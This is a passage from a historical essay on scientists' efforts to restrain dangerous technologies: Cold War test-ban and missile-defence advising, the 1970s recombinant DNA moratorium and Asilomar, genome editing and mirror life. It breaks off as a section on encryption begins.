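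In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach them. A month later Eisenhower moved the scientific committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made Killian his full-time science adviser. PSAC had 18 members, who met for two days a month and supervised panels involving several hundred other scientists. According to the *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, its main purpose was to give the president and his budget office independent advice to weigh against the sometimes self-serving proposals of government departments.

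PSAC also had little competition. In *Tumult*, Stever (2002) recalls that under Eisenhower the committee and the science adviser were almost the only people in the White House working on national security. The president had few other places to check an Army claim that a new weapon would work. Eisenhower declined to deploy a missile defence after consulting PSAC, and Kennedy's science advisers later persuaded him to do the same.

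The committee failed to secure a treaty banning nuclear tests, even though the president was sympathetic. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how Hans Bethe and I. I. Rabi, both veterans of the Manhattan Project, urged Eisenhower to seek a test ban. He already wanted one but had been unable to persuade his own administration in 1954. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958 but did not agree on a treaty. According to Garwin, Eisenhower regarded the lack of a treaty as his greatest failure.

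One obstacle to a test ban was verification, because the United States wanted more inspections of suspicious tremors inside the Soviet Union than the Soviet government would allow. Another was disagreement among the experts. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* summarises a 1962 book by the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who identified a group around Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence that thought an arms race was unavoidable until the two countries settled their political differences. Officials who disliked PSAC's advice on testing could turn to that group.

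### Fallout and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

Fallout gave critics of nuclear testing an argument the public could follow. In March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific, and the wind carried radioactive debris onto an inhabited atoll and a Japanese fishing boat. Von Hippel writes that the American government covered up the harm to the islanders, but the boat's crew returned to Japan with radiation sickness and one died. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos ten years earlier, calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity its tests released. Gronlund writes in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (2023) that press coverage of his findings added to the outrage.

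About half the radioactivity from the largest tests rose into the stratosphere and came down slowly all over the world. It included strontium-90, which the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. By 1959 strontium-90 was appearing in American wheat and milk, according to *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of public attitudes to nuclear weapons. In a survey that ran from 1959 to 1970, volunteers in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90 in them. Some of those teeth must have arrived too late to affect a treaty signed in 1963.

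In 1957 Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began a petition against nuclear testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and the worldwide total reached 11,000 within months. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and questioned him about Communist involvement.

Andrei Sakharov made much the same case in the Soviet Union, but unlike Pauling, who was an outside expert, he had helped build his country's hydrogen bomb. Both men estimated that radioactive carbon from the tests would eventually harm millions of people. At a meeting in 1961, Sakharov told Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that most of the large tests then planned were unnecessary. Khrushchev went ahead with the testing, answering that it would deter the Americans and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

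In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The following summer they and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

The crisis best explains the timing. Pauling had collected his signatures six years earlier, and nothing scientists learned about fallout in the winter of 1962 would account for Khrushchev's change of mind. Scientists more plausibly influenced what the treaty covered, because it banned the kinds of test that spread fallout. But each side could also detect those tests without sending inspectors into the other's territory, so the terms might have been similar even if fallout had been harmless. Bridger gives Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, a key role in getting the treaty ratified in Washington.

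Whatever led to the treaty, it required little sacrifice from the governments that signed it. Both superpowers kept developing new warheads through underground tests. France and China, which began testing later than the superpowers, refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. This fits the prediction that after a technology is deployed, experts mainly win restrictions that powerful groups can accept.

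### Missile defence, 1967–1972

The dispute over missile defence put more money at stake. In the 1960s an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system consisted of radars and interceptor rockets that would destroy incoming warheads with nuclear explosions. Every year the Army had a new version ready for deployment, and a PSAC panel told the president in a top-secret memo that an enemy could defeat it with decoys and other countermeasures, or simply by firing more warheads.

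President Johnson stopped following this advice in 1967, when Republicans, including Richard Nixon, were preparing to accuse him of leaving the country undefended. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, opposed deploying a missile defence and brought in every current and former presidential science adviser and director of defence research to meet Johnson. All but one of them argued against deployment. In September McNamara nevertheless announced a limited system called Sentinel, supposedly to defend against China, which had no long-range missiles.

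Garwin and Bethe then published the technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American* in March 1968. The Defense Department cleared the article only after they insisted. Members of Congress could now read the kind of argument that presidents had been receiving in secret.

The Army planned to put 13 of the Sentinel missile defence system's 17 sites near major cities. People who had ignored missile defence for years objected once surveyors arrived in their suburbs. Near Chicago, physicists from the Argonne National Laboratory wrote fact sheets and gave talks, and Gronlund recounts that Pentagon officials who came to explain the project met a hostile and well-informed audience. Residents most feared an accidental explosion, but scientists disagreed about the risk. According to Time's *The ABM*, the Argonne physicist David Inglis thought it was a serious danger, whereas Bethe was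 untroubled by it.

In March 1969 Nixon, now president, moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. Opposition continued, which suggests that fear of living beside a warhead was not its only source. The Senate split evenly that August, and construction of the first two sites went ahead after Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie.

The technical criticism remained after the move, and the government struggled to find independent experts to answer it. In a poll at a 1969 physics meeting, 76 percent of the 1,216 physicists who voted opposed Safeguard. A senator asked Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, to name supporters who did not depend on the Pentagon for work. Laird named eight, and the committee invited four of them. Three testified, including Teller, but they did not try to rebut the technical objections. Nixon had few eminent physicists on his side,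 whereas Truman had been able to choose between two groups of them in 1950.

Congress kept paying for the programme after the Senate vote, and Doty (1972), in *Can Investigations Improve Scientific Advice?*, put the cost since then at $4 billion. Bridger therefore overstates the scientists' success in concluding that they swayed Congress against it. The narrow vote did persuade the administration that the system had a doubtful future and was worth more as a bargaining chip. The ABM Treaty of 1972 and a 1974 protocol limited each superpower to one site with 100 interceptors.

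Protest and expertise both helped reduce the original plan for 17 American missile-defense sites. Scientists had made the same technical case for a decade without stirring the public, and the residents' complaints alone would probably have ended when the sites were moved to the countryside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited the number of sites, also needed Soviet consent.

The historian Benjamin Wilson challenges the heroic version of this story in his book *Strange Stability*. According to Matias's (2026) essay on the book, Wilson found that Garwin and Bethe's first draft supported the weapon and that editors at *Scientific American* steered them towards opposing it. Both men also held contracts with weapons makers. If Wilson is right about the draft, the editors deserve some of the credit, though the published article's effect on Congress would be the same.

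Wilson argues more broadly, in an interview in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), that the advisers dismissed disarmament as unrealistic and always recommended more weapons research, which suited the institutions they worked with. The two treaties fit that description, since one allowed underground tests and the other research on missile defence. Financial interest does less to explain why advisers fought against deployment, because contractors stood to earn a great deal from building the system.

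### Confidential advice or public criticism

Few advisers did what Garwin and Bethe had done. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel examined why in *Advice and Dissent* (1974), a book that grew out of the student protests of the late 1960s. According to its chapter *The Advisor's Dilemma*, advisers who criticise a policy in public will probably lose their access to officials and secret information. Those who keep quiet may find officials using their names to promote a policy they oppose.

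The missile-defence hearings provided examples of the second danger. When senators asked David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, which outside scientists he had consulted, he named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he and Packard had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought the deployment unwise. The following year John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, said a panel of scientists had found that the equipment would do its job, but two of the panel's members wrote to the Senate denying this.

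Advisers usually gave three reasons for staying silent: they owed the government confidentiality, as a lawyer owes a client; the elected president was responsible for policy; and a lone scientist could not win anyway. Primack and von Hippel rejected the first two because they thought an adviser's first duty was to the public. They answered the third with cases in which a determined scientist had won.

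They took more seriously the worry that a government would replace an outspoken adviser with a compliant one. They replied that advisers tend to overestimate how much they will achieve later by staying quiet now. In 1966, for example, a group of academic scientists known as Jason reported in secret that bombing North Vietnam was ineffective. McNamara used the report to argue against more bombing, but Johnson rejected his advice. The military adopted part of the scientists' alternative, a barrier of electronic sensors, but also kept bombing. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his advisory posts and said he had been "a dupe".

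Garwin's experience shows that advisers could influence policy by going public, but that other advisers might object. He had led a review of the supersonic transport, a proposed airliner, for the Nixon administration. In 1970 he told Congress that the aircraft would be wasteful and might damage the environment, and Congress ended its funding the next year. Killian, the first head of PSAC, thought that members who could not support the president should resign, and wrote years later that he still could not defend what Garwin had done. Yet before testifying on missile defence, PSAC members had asked whether they should resign. Garwin recalls that Nixon's science adviser consulted the president and told them to stay.

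Others in the White House were less tolerant. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo about the committee's missile-defence work, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." In autumn 1972, members arrived for a meeting about improving their relations with the president and learned that he was disbanding the committee. In January 1973, Nixon announced that he was also closing the White House science office.

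Most accounts blame the abolition of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) on its members' public dissent over missile defence and the supersonic airliner. Stever, who took on some of the work of the White House science office abolished with it, calls that explanation too simple. Kennedy's national security staff had already taken over much of PSAC's military business. The committee's agenda had spread to subjects such as pollution, where technical knowledge could settle fewer questions, and the Vietnam War had damaged trust on both sides. Dissent probably explains why Nixon abolished the committee rather than continuing to ignore it. By then the members had much less private influence to lose than their predecessors had under Eisenhower.

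### Channels to Moscow

Scientists could also try to change the other side's position. In 1957 Rotblat and the philosopher Bertrand Russell founded the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs met as individuals. A smaller group followed in the 1960s under Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Several members on each side advised their governments.

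At first Soviet scientists saw nothing wrong with missile defence. Their American counterparts argued that each side would answer the other's defences by building more missiles, and the Soviet leadership eventually accepted limits. In 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report crediting the ABM Treaty to these discussions. He was assessing his own work, but it is hard to see how else an argument first made by American advisers could have become familiar in Moscow so early. The Soviet leaders may still have agreed mainly because they feared the cost of competing with American technology.

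The clearest success of these contacts came in the 1980s. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and the Reagan administration refused to join him. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, suggested to von Hippel that outsiders might verify the halt. By July 1986 seismologists working with an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, were running a monitoring station near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

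Disagreement over inspections had blocked a complete test ban for more than twenty years, but now the Soviet government was letting private American citizens set up instruments on its territory. Members of Congress pressed for negotiations, and in 1992 Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests.

The same circle of scientists helped settle a dispute over the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons. The two governments had signed it in 1974 but disagreed about how to measure the size of a test. The scientists proposed that teams from both countries use both sides' methods to measure one explosion in each country. The governments did so in 1988 and ratified the treaty in 1990. Gronlund credits a few scientists with the ratification, and the long deadlock before their proposal supports her view.

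Von Hippel took part in these events, so his account may favour the scientists, but the order of events supports him. That order also shows how much the scientists depended on Gorbachev. Sakharov and Velikhov both had a Soviet leader's attention, but Gorbachev, whom Velikhov advised, had already decided to stop testing.

### Refusing money for Star Wars

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, a plan to shoot down missiles with lasers and interceptors in space. Teller had lobbied for missile defence for years. The White House science council had no say in the decision, and one member, the Nobel laureate John Bardeen, resigned.

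In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a pledge to refuse research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. Within six months, 54 percent of the faculty in the country's 14 leading physics departments had signed, according to one of the organisers. By May 1986 it had 6,500 signatures from academic scientists and engineers.

The boycott was unlikely to stop the work, because the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore and large aerospace companies did much of it, and Bridger notes that thousands of other scientists took the contracts. Many signers also kept their other military funding, so they gave up less than if they had left defence work altogether.

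Academics who signed the pledge did deny the programme their universities' prestige. An official had explained that "this office is trying to sell something to Congress" and that a grant to a researcher at MIT would help. The signatories also supported a technical case that others were making in detail. A congressional study in 1984 and an American Physical Society review in 1987 both found that the hoped-for defences were far out of reach.

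The programme never got beyond research, and President Clinton ended it in 1993. Gronlund, who co-wrote a report on the pledge, thinks expert opposition damaged the programme politically, but the technology was also not ready, and the Soviet Union had collapsed in 1991. No one has shown that the pledge itself stopped a project or cut a budget.

### What was left by 2026

In 1995 the Jason group advised that the United States could safely accept a permanent end to nuclear testing, and Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year. The Senate refused to ratify it. By 2024, 177 countries had ratified the treaty, but France and Britain were the only nuclear-armed states among them, and it had not come into force.

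In October 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. But the Department of Energy is responsible for such tests, and later statements by senior officials left unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions, as Lewis and Stein (2025) discuss in their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing*. Experts interviewed for *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) said that other countries would follow the US in returning to full testing and use the tests to catch up.

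The old argument that a country could cheat on a test ban has also returned. In the 1990s opponents of a complete ban said that a country could muffle a small nuclear test by setting it off in a large cavern, and American seismologists worked to refute them. In September 2026 the NNSA, which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) links the experiment to allegations that China is muffling nuclear tests.

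The limits on missile defence ended sooner. In 2000 Clinton postponed a new system, partly because it was weak against countermeasures, the objection Garwin and Bethe had raised in 1968. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and deployed interceptors, although scientists still disputed whether they would work. In 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a national missile shield that revives the idea of interceptors in space.

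New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. By October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) described an absence of arms control between the United States and Russia. The visits would let American and Chinese officials see some of each other's nuclear sites, a modest version of the openness that Bohr had wanted before the first bomb was finished.

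## Recombinant DNA and the biologists who paused their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. They use an enzyme to cut open a small piece of carrier DNA, often a plasmid, which is a ring of DNA separate from a bacterium's main chromosome. They insert a gene from another organism into the carrier and put it into a bacterium, which copies the carrier each time the bacterium divides. The bacterium may also make the protein that the gene encodes, so a vat of bacteria can produce human insulin.

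Most researchers used *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and pass their new genes to other bacteria. Those genes might make infections resistant to antibiotics, produce a toxin or cause cancer, although nobody had seen any of this happen.

### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

The dispute began in 1971, when the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, and she described the work at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist there, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant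 DNA*. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other colleagues and dropped the plan to put SV40 into *E. coli*. Pollack had to persuade only Berg, who could make the decision alone.

That changed in 1973, when Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much simpler way to join and copy DNA. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of Berg's part in the affair, describes how researchers began telephoning him for materials. Some wanted to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment" and had not considered the dangers. That summer, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

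In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Its eleven signers included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signers admitted they were judging potential rather than demonstrated risk. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

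Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Szilard's plan to withhold papers on fission had failed in 1939 because one team in Paris refused. The biologists had an easier task because few laboratories could yet do the work, many of the leading researchers had signed the letter, and the planned meeting meant the pause would probably last months rather than years.

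### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 people, nearly all of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in the last week of February 1975. They had hardly any data and could not agree on the risks. Watson, who already regretted signing the letter, wanted to end the moratorium with or without rules. On the last evening, several lawyers frightened the audience by explaining that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. One of them, Alex Capron, told the scientists they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because society should make that decision.

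The organisers drafted recommendations late into the night, and nearly everyone accepted them the next morning. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) concluded that most experiments could go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk, from minimal to high. A few, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were too risky for any existing laboratory. The organisers thought research might show many of the hazards to be smaller than they feared, but they warned that serious problems might come later, when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale.

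The NIH then spent sixteen months turning these recommendations into detailed rules, which it issued on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described the rules as stricter than the Asilomar statement. Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organisers, explained how they worked in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

The rules combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, which meant ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which meant an isolated facility built for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment meant using bacteria and carrier DNA that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Its lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which grows poorly in the gut. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the strain or its carrier DNA until no more than one in 100 million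 of the carriers survived in natural conditions. EK3 systems had to pass further tests in animals.

Each experiment needed a level of both. The table shows some requirements for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers inserted a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the inserted DNA | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
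| Other mammals, and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

Primate DNA required the strictest containment because it was the most likely to contain viruses that infect people. At the start of 1977 no system had qualified as EK3, so a shotgun experiment with primate DNA required one of the few P4 laboratories. Researchers could use containment one step lower if they purified a harmless fragment before inserting it. A shotgun experiment with bird DNA required P3 and EK2, for example, but a 99 percent pure fragment required only P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1. The rules banned some work, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

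No law backed these rules. The NIH made them a condition of its funding, so they bound its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies soon applied them to the researchers they funded. Companies that paid for their own research had no grant to lose, but most companies chose to comply, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

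Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, issued its recombinant DNA guidelines before finishing a study of their environmental effects. He defended that decision in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writing that the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Because he was defending his own decision, he had some reason to stress the urgency. But if he was right, voluntary restraint was already weakening little more than a year after Asilomar, before anyone had a product to sell.

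### Cambridge writes its own rules

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened an evening public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in the city for the riskier experiments. Vellucci, who had long enjoyed fighting the university, talked of Frankenstein's monster, but he also argued more seriously that "no one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake."

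Harvard and MIT agreed to stop experiments at the P3 level while a citizens' board studied the question. Its members included a nun, an engineer and a community activist. They visited laboratories, met twice a week through the autumn and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In February 1977 the city council followed the board's advice and let the work resume under a local ordinance.

Aidinoff and Kaiser stress in *We've Been Here Before* that Cambridge went beyond the federal rules by creating its own biohazards committee and inspecting laboratories. Time's *Doomsday* called the city's standards only slightly stricter, but the ordinance applied to everyone in the city, including companies that the NIH could not regulate. Civic groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley, San Diego and other cities debated rules of their own.

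The delay set back some biologists' work. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that in spring 1977 researchers at the University of California made a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued without the moratorium. Scientists who had accepted a pause they designed themselves resented one that applied to Cambridge but not to their competitors.

### The federal bills of 1977 and 1978

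Many researchers therefore asked Congress in early 1977 to set uniform national rules, but they soon disliked what it proposed. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have moved regulation from the NIH and its parent department to a national commission that could license laboratories. Six of the eleven commissioners would have been non-biologists. Kennedy also wanted cities and states to be able to impose stricter rules, which the researchers had hoped to prevent.

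Scientists organised against the bill. Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups had agreed on principles that included keeping authority in the existing health department and giving researchers substantial representation on local safety committees. Harlyn Halvorson, a Brandeis University biologist who led the effort, argued that four years of experiments had shown no increase in the bacteria's ability to cause disease. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA and hired a lobbyist. The chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill, but congressional staff found mistakes in it and wrote another.

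Berg told Congress that controls on the content and methods of research would discourage young scientists. He and his allies were credible witnesses because they had first raised the alarm, although some listeners must have wondered why they now opposed a law.

Bills passed committees in both chambers, but neither the full House nor the full Senate voted on one. Distillations reports that Kennedy withdrew his support after scientists opposed the bill, and Fredrickson says that legislators lost enthusiasm as scientists made their appeals. This is good evidence of influence, because legislation had the support of the Carter administration as well as the committees. But it also helped the scientists that several influential senators rejected Kennedy's position on local rules and that the accidents people feared did not happen. The scientists also needed only delay, because the NIH would stay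 in charge if Congress did nothing. One university lobbyist hoped that the Senate would leave Kennedy's bill alone "so it can fester awhile".

The scientists did make concessions to outsiders. At the end of 1978 the government added 14 members to the NIH's recombinant DNA committee, including six non-biologists. The power to appoint members moved from the director of the NIH to the health secretary, Joseph Califano. He also told regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to private companies.

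### Why the rules became looser

The same revision relaxed the guidelines, and the NIH kept relaxing them. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which researchers used in about 80 percent of studies. In July 1981 it exempted that strain almost completely.

David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, wanted to go further. In April 1981 he and a colleague proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the rules compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. Distillations dates the end of compulsory rules to 1981, but Johnson described the 1982 vote in detail only a few months after it took place.

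Biologists gave a scientific reason for changing their minds. Few of the people who wrote the first guidelines had studied infectious disease. Fredrickson thought infection experts would have told them that the laboratory strain was unlikely to cause an epidemic. By early 1978, Berg could point to more than 250 studies with no sign of harm. So the biologists who developed the technology had overestimated its danger, partly because they had consulted too few outside experts.

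Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, said that the NIH was weakening its rules without scientific criteria and had no programme to measure the risks. Environmental lobbyists thought that the agency wanted looser rules in place before Congress acted. An NIH spokesman replied that the proposals were older than the bill then before Congress. The NIH did plan one risk experiment. An opponent of the research sued to block it but lost in March 1978.

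Some biologists also had money at stake. Cohen and Boyer applied for a patent on their method in 1974, the year they signed Berg's letter. Boyer helped found Genentech two years later. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent genetically engineered life forms. Genentech's shares doubled as soon as they went on sale that October. George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, complained that pioneers of the research sat on the boards of companies that hoped to profit from it.

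The later safety record supports the biologists' revised view, whatever their motives. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. Both had reputations to protect, but an outbreak traced to recombinant DNA would have been hard to hide for twenty years.

Most of the loosening came before genetically engineered insulin went on sale in 1982, so deployment did not cause the change. By then, the leading biologists no longer wanted restrictions, so the case provides little evidence about whether they could have imposed limits on an industry that already had products to sell.

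Biologists would probably have found it harder to pause their research in 1980. In 1974, when Berg's letter called for a pause, a few people could stop the field by agreeing to stop their own work. By 1980 the NIH was paying for more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, and companies were paying for others. A second pause would have needed the consent of thousands of researchers, their employers and their investors.

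### Altered organisms outdoors

The first guidelines had banned the release of altered organisms, but the NIH later allowed exceptions. In 1983 it approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who opposed genetic engineering, sued with several environmental groups. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects, and the researchers could not carry it out until 1987. The expert committee had recommended approval, but its recommendation was not final once the research moved outside the laboratory.

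By the 1990s the committee was mainly reviewing gene therapy, in which doctors put new genes into patients' cells. In *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996), the NIH proposed to abolish it. Instead, the agency made the committee smaller and took away its power to approve gene therapy trials, leaving that to the Food and Drug Administration. In 2019 the NIH replaced the committee with a panel on new biotechnologies. Haas expected experts in official posts to keep their influence after an alarm had passed. This committee lasted 45 years, but it lost most of its power as the danger it had been set up to control came to seem small.

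### Three readings of Asilomar

In February 2025 more than 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, said people remember the original meeting in three competing ways: as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, or an elite attempt to avoid regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

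Berg and Singer defended the meeting as responsible self-government. They argued that scientists had noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped work and accepted strict rules that the government could relax as evidence came in. Scientists universally observed the moratorium, which strongly supports this view. But the moratorium lasted only until Asilomar, and after June 1976 compliance depended heavily on the NIH's control of research money.

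Watson came to think the alarm was needless, and in 1977 he called the affair "hopelessly overblown". The safety record supports him. But Berg's committee could not have known in 1974 how the experiments would turn out, and finding out was well worth a pause of some months. Watson's complaint is stronger when applied to the years of dispute that followed, which better advice on infectious disease might have shortened.

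The suspicion that scientists wanted to keep outsiders out comes partly from their own words. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) quotes a 1974 talk in which Baltimore described the coming conference as a way of "avoiding governmental responses". Stevens and Newman are on the board of a group that campaigns on biotechnology, but Capron's account agrees with theirs. He recalls in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers warned the scientists to be careful or others would step in. The organisers also kept ethical questions, such as the genetic engineering of people, off the agenda. Berg and Singer say this was deliberate, because time was short and such uses were far off.

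If the aim was to keep the public out of decisions about the research, Asilomar failed. Newspapers spread the story, and within two years a nun was helping to set the rules for Harvard's laboratories. Scientists had more success keeping out federal legislation, but through lobbying in 1977 and 1978 rather than through Asilomar. The biologists seem to have wanted to prevent both an accident and a law.

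Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. They point out that Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry after it passed its ordinance. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, so the city's success shows only that local rules did little harm. A small scandal at Harvard is better evidence for their argument. A researcher there was accused of doing experiments that required more containment than his laboratory had, and nobody reported it until a local citizen complained to the NIH. Investigators found that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained approval. The extra oversight of the 1970s was valuable for checking whether scientists kept their promises and for giving a say to people who had not been at Asilomar. It did not uncover a biological hazard that scientists had missed.

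The organisers of the 2025 meeting tried to answer the charge of exclusion by inviting social scientists, artists, policymakers and 60 young researchers. Stevens and Newman were unconvinced. They objected to limits on reporting and said the organisers had refused entry to at least one scientist who was a critic. They also noted that human genetic engineering was again missing from the agenda.

### Heritable genome editing and mirror life

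Scientists had separately tried to restrain human genetic engineering. In the 2010s a tool called CRISPR made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. If doctors edit an embryo, the child can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to create children from edited embryos until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed to its use.

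In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Scientists' informal norm against such editing had discouraged most researchers, but it could not stop one who was willing to ignore it.

The biologists of 1974 faced a question that experiments could help answer. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the ban on editing human embryos, puts uncertainty about how the new organisms would behave at the centre of the earlier debate. As more data reduced that uncertainty, the disagreement faded. Data can show whether embryo editing is safe, but not whether parents should be allowed to choose their descendants' genes.

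The most recent attempt concerns mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence showed they would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell herself.

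Mirror life was on the agenda at Asilomar two months later. Stevens and Newman complained that the advance materials dealt more with how the research might proceed than with whether to stop it. Some critics also wondered why a technology nobody could yet build was getting so much attention when existing research on dangerous viruses got little.

Restraint is easy for now because mirror cells are still a distant prospect. The scientists who signed Berg's letter gave up experiments they could have started at once, but most biologists lose nothing by promising not to build a mirror cell. No company sells mirror cells and no patient depends on them. The promise will become harder to keep if the necessary tools spread. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that the pause of the 1970s was possible because very few people could do the work. He finds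 it hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar succeeding today, when the tools for altering genes are cheap and widely available.

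## Cryptographers and government access to encrypted messages

Cryptographers, who design and break methods of keeping messages secret, have mostly asked governments not to interfere with their technology, whereas the biologists of 1974 asked for limits on theirs. Since the 1970s, police and intelligence agencies have tried to restrict strong encryption or to keep a way of reading what it protects. Cryptographers have usually won these disputes when they were public, but often with powerful companies on their side.

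### How encryption works and when it came into use

Encryption uses a secret number, called a key, to turn a message into text that nobody can read without the right key. Until the 1970s, the sender and the recipient both needed the same secret key, so they first had to meet or trust a courier. Public-key cryptography removed that need. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two people could agree on a key while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent.

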